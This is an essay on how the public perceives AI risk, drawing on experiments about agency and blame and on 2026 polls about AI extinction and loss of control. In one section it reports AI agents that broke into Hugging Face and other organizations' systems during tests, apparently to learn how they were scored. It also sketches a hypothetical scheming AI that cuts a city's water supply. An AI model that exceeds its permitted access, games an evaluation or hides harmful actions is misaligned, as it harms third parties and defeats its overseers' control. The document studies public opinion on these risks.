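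The design probably understates how threatening an autonomous AI could be. Corion, the fictional assistant, wanted only harmless things, such as to read about the weather. All participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped, which may have made them feel sorry for it. And they rated the danger of AI in general, so their ratings would change only if reading about one assistant changed their opinion of the whole technology.

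Autonomy had no effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments, even though people who thought AI was more harmful also tended to support bans. A small rise in concern may not be enough to change what people want done. The questions were also a poor match for the danger, since one was about banning humans enhanced with AI.

An earlier experiment with robots, which Pauketat and colleagues cite, found a larger effect. People who read that robots were autonomous saw them as a greater threat to human safety, jobs and identity, and were more in favour of halting research on them. Robots have bodies, which may make it easier to picture them hurting someone. Since then, people have also grown more used to machines that act independently.

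### The experiment that is missing

Corion was autonomous but harmless, and the hiring algorithm did harm without scheming. To test Gilbert's argument on AI risk, researchers would have to tell some people that an AI disaster was the work of a scheming agent, and tell others that the same disaster was an accident or a slow social process. A search found no such experiment, so the central claim about AI appears to be untested.

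Other studies come close to testing whether an agent makes a danger more alarming. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gives people briefings about AI in more or less human-like language and asks them, among other things, about humans losing control. This changes how human AI sounds but leaves open what kind of disaster people have in mind. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had 400 American voters and 120 experts rate 18 dangers from AI, including accidents, misuse and threats to human existence. But these dangers also differ in size and likelihood, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of an agent.

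*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The camps differed in how important they thought AI safety was. Seeing AI as an agent may make experts worry more, but experts who have already decided that AI is dangerous may also be more willing to call it an agent, and both views might come from knowing the same technical arguments.

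The missing experiment could describe a city whose water supply fails, killing 200 people, and vary the cause. In the first version, an AI that manages the network hides its actions and cuts off the water because this helps it reach a goal of its own. In the second, the supply fails because the same AI misreads a sensor. In the third, the city has gradually replaced its engineers with software, each time for a sensible saving, until nobody is left who can repair the pumps.

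The third version would normally also be the slowest, so the experimenters would have to vary speed separately, giving each cause a sudden form and a gradual one, for six versions in all. For example, an AI could sabotage the pumps in one night or neglect them for ten years. Every version would give the same death toll, year and 1 in 100 chance. A seventh version, in which a flood ruins the pumps, would show how AI compares with an impersonal hazard. The existing studies mostly compare machines with people, so they can't show whether a harmful AI alarms people almost as much as a terrorist does or only slightly more than bad weather does.

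Participants would say how worried they were and then divide a fixed budget between preventing this disaster and preventing others. They should also say whether they thought the AI meant harm and how likely they thought the disaster was. Someone who finds a scheming AI too much like a film may not believe the stated odds, and her low worry would then reflect doubt about the scenario more than indifference to hostile agents.

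If Gilbert is right about intention, the scheming AI should alarm people more than the faulty one, even when both act equally fast. If people judge machines by results, the two should alarm them equally, because the same number of people die. If alarm depends on suddenness, the quick versions should alarm people more than the slow ones, whatever the cause.

Such an experiment would need many participants. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs roughly 16 / *d*² people. Detecting an effect of 0.4, about the size of the gap between outrage at the specialist and outrage at the algorithm, would take about 100 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.11, as in the largest Corion experiment, would take about 1,300 per group.

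### Anger at the makers

People who don't see a machine as an enemy may still see the company that built it as one. Ladak and colleagues found that participants rated a corporation much higher in moral agency than any of the 14 AIs. They also cite an experiment in which a human, a corporation or a robot chose a fertilizer that polluted the groundwater. People blamed the robot somewhat, but less than the human or the corporation.

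Bigman and colleagues showed that people's opinion of a machine's makers affects how they judge the machine. They told 783 Americans and Canadians about discrimination at Amazon by either a man or an algorithm. They also told some participants that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and others that it came from one known for treating them well.

| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
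|---|---|---|
| A man | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm by a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm by an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When its makers were described as sexist, the algorithm provoked as much outrage as the man. This qualifies a remark in *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) that people seem to put little blame on the human creators of discriminatory AI. People may overlook the makers until somebody describes them. Some of the outrage at the algorithm may also have been anger at a sexist workplace, regardless of what the software did.

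People may also blame the company that uses an algorithm. In another of Bigman and colleagues' experiments, 458 people rated their outrage at a company's hiring practices before and after learning that it had discriminated. Outrage rose by 49 points when a person had screened the applications and by 41 when an algorithm had. But people already disliked the use of an algorithm, so final outrage was about equal, at 60 for the person and 65 for the algorithm. Hidalgo and colleagues likewise found that when an organization delegates work to AI, people shift responsibility to those higher in the chain of command.

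Courts might be more lenient. When 225 men considered a lawsuit for intentional discrimination, they rated the company's liability at 67 out of 100 if a person had discriminated and 49 if an algorithm had. They had read that the law required proof of intent, so they may have just been applying it. A company that harms people through an AI could therefore face public anger and still be hard to punish under laws that require proof of intent.

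If people do direct their anger at the makers, AI risk looks more like climate change than like terrorism. Like the company with the leaking tanker, an AI developer would foresee the harm without wanting it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* points out that leading AI laboratories have themselves warned of dangers comparable to nuclear war and called for the world to prioritize AI safety. As with the chief executive in Knobe's experiment, people may call the harm intentional if the developer seemed not to care, and be outraged even if they think of AI as a mere tool.

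If an AI system seized control, its developer would be easier to blame than those responsible for global warming. Oil companies share the guilt with everyone who drives, but the developer would have built the system that did the harm. Few companies can build the most advanced systems, just as few made CFCs, so public anger would also have a clear target.

Gradual disempowerment would spread blame much more widely, over every employer that replaced its staff and every customer who chose the cheaper service. Hidalgo and colleagues' results suggest that people might not be very angry to begin with. Participants who read about workers losing their jobs generally reacted less negatively if the cause was new technology than if it was outsourcing or foreign workers.

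## What surveys show about public alarm over AI

Nobody seems to have run the experiment with the scheming AI, but pollsters questioned many thousands of Americans about AI in 2026. Until recently, researchers seldom asked the public about AI that might take over. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can, was almost absent from them. The newest polls do cover extinction and loss of control. Most Americans say they worry about both, but they seem to worry at least as much about lost jobs and people misusing AI. The polls therefore don't seem to show the special alarm about hostile machines that Gilbert's argument would lead one to expect.

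### Fear for the survival of humanity

Pollsters asked Americans about the end of humanity at least three times in September and October 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey for Politico, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes one for ABC News and the Washington Post. The third is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, gives the sample size for the Quinnipiac survey.

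| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September, 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| ABC News and Washington Post | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |

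Between 33 and 38 per cent of respondents gave the strongest answers, counting "almost certain" and "significant" together. The headlines look more dramatic because they include milder answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) counts people who see a moderate risk in its majority, and Quinnipiac's headline figure of 73 per cent includes those who are only somewhat concerned.

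Wording matters just as much. YouGov (2023) found that 46 per cent of 20,810 Americans surveyed in April 2023 were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. That November, the figure was 43 per cent of 1,989 people. Quinnipiac's later figure of 73 per cent came from asking whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. It's easier to worry about that than about AI actually ending the human race, so the higher figure doesn't show that fear of extinction has jumped. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives figures for September 2026 of 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives, both well below 73.

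People who are more familiar with AI are more worried about it. In an older survey, YouGov found that 63 per cent of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Familiarity doesn't seem to make AI less frightening, though it may be why influenza frightens people less than anthrax does. Perhaps people who talk to a chatbot every day find it easier to imagine that it has goals, or perhaps people interested in AI both use it more and hear more of the warnings.

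### AI and climate change on the same list

Few surveys allow a direct comparison between AI and climate change. In one that does, YouGov asked Americans about AI tools and also had them judge nine possible causes of human extinction. Seventy per cent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 67 per cent said the same of a world war. The figure for AI was 44 per cent, ahead of only a worldwide inability to have children and an alien invasion. An alien invasion would involve a hostile agent, but it came last at 25 per cent, presumably because few people believe it will happen.

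YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Fifty-five per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. Gilbert would expect nuclear war to rank above climate change, since someone has to launch the missiles. But climate change also ranked above a pandemic, which spreads much faster and has no enemy behind it either, so suddenness does not explain the order.

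A search found no 2026 survey that asked about both AI and climate change in one list, so this looser comparison uses two polls. In April, 39 per cent of Americans told Pew that climate change was a very big problem for the country, and in September 38 per cent told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI and human survival. The similar percentages don't mean much because the questions are so different. Someone may see AI as a grave danger for the future without considering it a national problem today. Still, these polls provide no evidence that Americans fear AI much more than climate change.

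*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a poll that comes closer. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked people how important various goals were for American policy on AI. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most said the same about limiting environmental harm, but the newspaper lists that goal among those with less support. The questions were probably part of AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September (AP-NORC, 2026).

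This result doesn't support Gilbert, because almost as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to preserve human control. A worker can lose her job to software that has no hostile intent.

### Rogue machines, lost jobs and human misuse

If intention drives alarm, people should worry more about an AI that turns on them than about impersonal effects such as unemployment. In the poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, respondents rated the risk of both kinds of danger from a single list.

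| Possible effect of AI | Americans who see a high risk | Does it involve a hostile agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Probably, though it could be the AI or a person using it |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | No |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | No |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% | No |
| Humans become extinct | 33% | The question doesn't specify |

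Hacking, the most hostile act on the list, worried the most people, which fits the idea that hostile agents cause more alarm. But extinction, which many people associate with films about killer robots, worried the fewest. The third item is close to gradual disempowerment, and nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of it as saw a high risk of extinction.

These answers may mainly reflect how likely people think each outcome is. Someone who puts the chance of mass unemployment at 60 per cent and the chance of extinction at 5 per cent would probably call only the first a high risk, yet extinction could be the far greater risk under the rule that multiplies likelihood by magnitude. The Americans Hoes and Gilardi surveyed also thought catastrophes less likely than everyday harms. So the list doesn't show that people would be calm about a takeover if they expected one.

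An early 2026 YouGov survey of Americans measured worry instead of risk and found a similar order. It asked about the effects of technology in general. Some 84 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83 per cent about privacy and 76 per cent about government surveillance, but only 41 per cent about a technology ending the human race. Surveillance has an obvious agent behind it, but it ranked below misinformation, which people often spread without meaning harm. However, people rated each effect separately, so their answers give little evidence of which one alarms them most.

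When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use them to harm others.

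Gilbert's argument can explain this quite well. A criminal who uses AI means harm and knows it is wrong, while people in experiments see less intention in a machine than in a human who does the same thing. But people have already used AI for fraud and hacking, so misuse may simply seem more likely.

Many Americans also seem to think AI companies have bad motives. In a survey of 2,064 adults in May 2026, large majorities thought that these companies encouraged AI use to gain power and to replace human workers, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents said they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Answers about job loss may therefore mix worry about an impersonal harm with anger at the companies.

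Some people may also be more easily alarmed than others. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans from a Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most worried group, which they called "Extreme Alarm", made up 29 per cent. The more a group worried about AI, the more serious its members thought driving dangers such as speeding were in their own communities. Worry about AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to see danger, whether from hostile machines or bad drivers.

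### Priority and action

As with climate change, people can say they are worried about AI without putting it first. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of the 5,062 adults surveyed from 28 September to 4 October were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. About as many were very concerned about people being unable to find work, but 74 per cent were very concerned about petrol and energy prices and 73 per cent about the prices of food and consumer goods.

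Public concern can change greatly within months. In January, before the war with Iran, 43 per cent were very concerned about energy prices. That share rose by 31 points in under nine months because of fuel prices, which people notice every time they fill a tank. No repeated question about AI has shown a rise nearly as large and fast. High energy prices affect people directly and can come suddenly. Some drivers may blame a government for them, but most of the people who set them intend no harm.

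These questions measure concern rather than priority. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll on voters' priorities from shortly before the November elections. The top three were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. AI was not among them, even though it had been in the news for weeks that summer.

Helplessness may be part of the reason, as Gilbert suggested for climate change. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI was his job, told the Associated Press that people relate to *The Terminator* and that he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

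Americans do support action on AI by others. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and 31 per cent did not. Neither question involved a sacrifice by respondents, though, and people are using AI more. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults in March, 51 per cent had used AI to research a topic, up from 37 per cent a year earlier.

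The clearest resistance is to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll, 72 per cent opposed a new one in their own community. But this is poor evidence that people fear AI as an enemy. When Quinnipiac asked opponents in March for their reasons, 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise, which are all impersonal, local harms. Quinnipiac offered only these three reasons, so opponents could not say that they objected to AI itself.

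### Before and after the summer of 2026

In a conversation that The Argument summarized, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to the public. A partial test of this came soon afterwards, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

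These events gave AI risk more of Gilbert's features. Agents had pursued a goal by breaking into other people's systems, and they had done it suddenly and in the present. But they weren't trying to hurt anyone, and they damaged computer systems rather than people. If an agent that breaks the rules is enough to cause alarm, worry about AI should have risen between the spring and autumn polls.

| Question | Earlier readings | September 2026 |
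|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | 44% more harm in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| Do you worry that technology could make your job obsolete? (Gallup, workers only) | 20% in 2025 | 27% |
| Are you concerned that AI will end humanity? (YouGov, liberals) | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| Are you concerned that AI will end humanity? (YouGov, conservatives) | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

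Only Quinnipiac's question has a reading from the months just before the incidents, and it barely changed. The March survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and the smaller September sample would have one of about 3.6. The margin for the difference is

√(3.3² + 3.6²) ≈ 4.9 points.

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, which rules out a large increase. But the question was about people's daily lives, so someone could be horrified by what the agents did and still find AI useful for everyday tasks.

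The Gallup figure, from Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), rose by 7 points in a year, but worry about jobs had been growing before any agent break-in. The share of employed Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI making their own jobs obsolete rose from 21 per cent in April 2025 to 30 per cent in March 2026. General concern had grown earlier still. In June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people aged 30 and over, most of that rise came in the first two years.

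YouGov's question comes closest to measuring fear of a hostile machine, but its baseline dates from 2023. AI has improved enormously since then, and any of the changes in that time could have alarmed liberals.

The September surveys measured opinion after both the incidents and a series of public warnings about AI. The Blaze describes warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone, followed by a call for a slower pace from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. In the same months, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, President Trump rejected the idea, and candidates in the midterm elections argued over data centres. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and Politico's pollsters began work the next day. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact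 of AI* also connects the subject with that week's warnings.

Polls from August would help separate the effect of the attack on Hugging Face from that of the executives' appeals, because by then the public knew about the attack but had not yet heard most of the appeals. Tracking worry about rogue agents and worry about jobs over the same months would also help. If, to use invented numbers, worry about rogue agents rose from 40 to 55 per cent and worry about jobs from 60 to 65, general gloom about AI might explain 5 points of each increase. The other 10 points of the rise in worry about agents would then be due to the incidents and anything else specific to agents. Even this comparison couldn't separate the effect of the agents' behaviour from that of Amodei's warning about it.

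The split between liberals and conservatives is easier to interpret than the overall trend. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity. An October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. A year later, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC News and Washington Post poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

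Atkinson and Jacquet pointed out the same pattern for climate change. Liberals and conservatives heard about the same break-ins, and if the human brain responded to hostile agents regardless of politics, both should have grown more worried. Conservatives may have followed Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax. The divide is still narrower than the one over climate. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and AP-NORC found that most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

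### A talk at Harvard

A smaller study measured people's views twice, an hour apart, so outside events could hardly have affected the result. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI might cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

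Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

That 20-point increase in the median exaggerates the change. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice. The median can jump because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent or 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers, so if 44 people had chosen a range above 60 per cent before the talk, one more person moving up would have raised it from 50 to 70 per cent.

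If the 35 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, 29 or more would have raised them only about 6 times in 100,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before moved most, with 9 raising their estimates and nobody lowering them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered them.

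The starting figure of 50 per cent doesn't measure public opinion, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk on a book about human extinction. Before the talk, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The rise is more informative, since each person's second answer is compared only with their own first answer. But sceptics who would never attend such a talk might react differently to it.

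The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to a persuasive speaker and felt they ought to agree, although the survey was anonymous. Others may have reconsidered because they had to answer the same question twice. Forty people completed only the first survey. If people Soares had failed to convince were more likely to skip the second, the average change would look too large. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Soares was both the speaker and one of the study's two authors, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study.

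The study suggests that a conversation can make an abstract danger seem more likely, at least for a while and for people willing to listen. It can't show whether the idea of a hostile agent was responsible. To test that, Soares could randomly split an audience, giving one half the same talk and the other half an equally good one about people gradually losing influence to AI. If the first group became more alarmed than the second, the hostile agent would be a plausible reason.

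### Researchers and the public

Climate scientists have generally been more alarmed about warming than the public. If the same were true of AI, researchers would be more worried than the public, and the public's calm might require an explanation like Gilbert's.

The figures that Kestin and Soares cite for comparison don't show such a gap. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction or severe disempowerment that was nearly the same as the one at Harvard, and their median estimate was 5 per cent. In October 2026, a third of Americans said the risk of human extinction from AI was high, which sounds more alarmed than 5 per cent.

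The poll and the survey of researchers may not show a real difference in alarm. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent might call that a high risk, as anyone would with a 5 per cent chance of an aeroplane crashing. The survey is also three years older than the poll, and researchers' views may have changed as much as AI has. A fair comparison would require asking both groups the same question in the same month.

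The researchers also disagreed with one another far more than climate scientists disagree about whether people are heating the planet. Their average estimate was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, so a minority must have given very high figures. If eight researchers in ten said 5 per cent and the other two said 61, for example, the median would be 5 and the average 16.2. People who listen to AI researchers can therefore find support for either calm or alarm.

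The public seems to have readily agreed with those who are alarmed about AI. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite. Only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, so more education doesn't guarantee more concern. The voters agreed that AI belonged among the world's priorities, which is much easier than ranking it above food prices.
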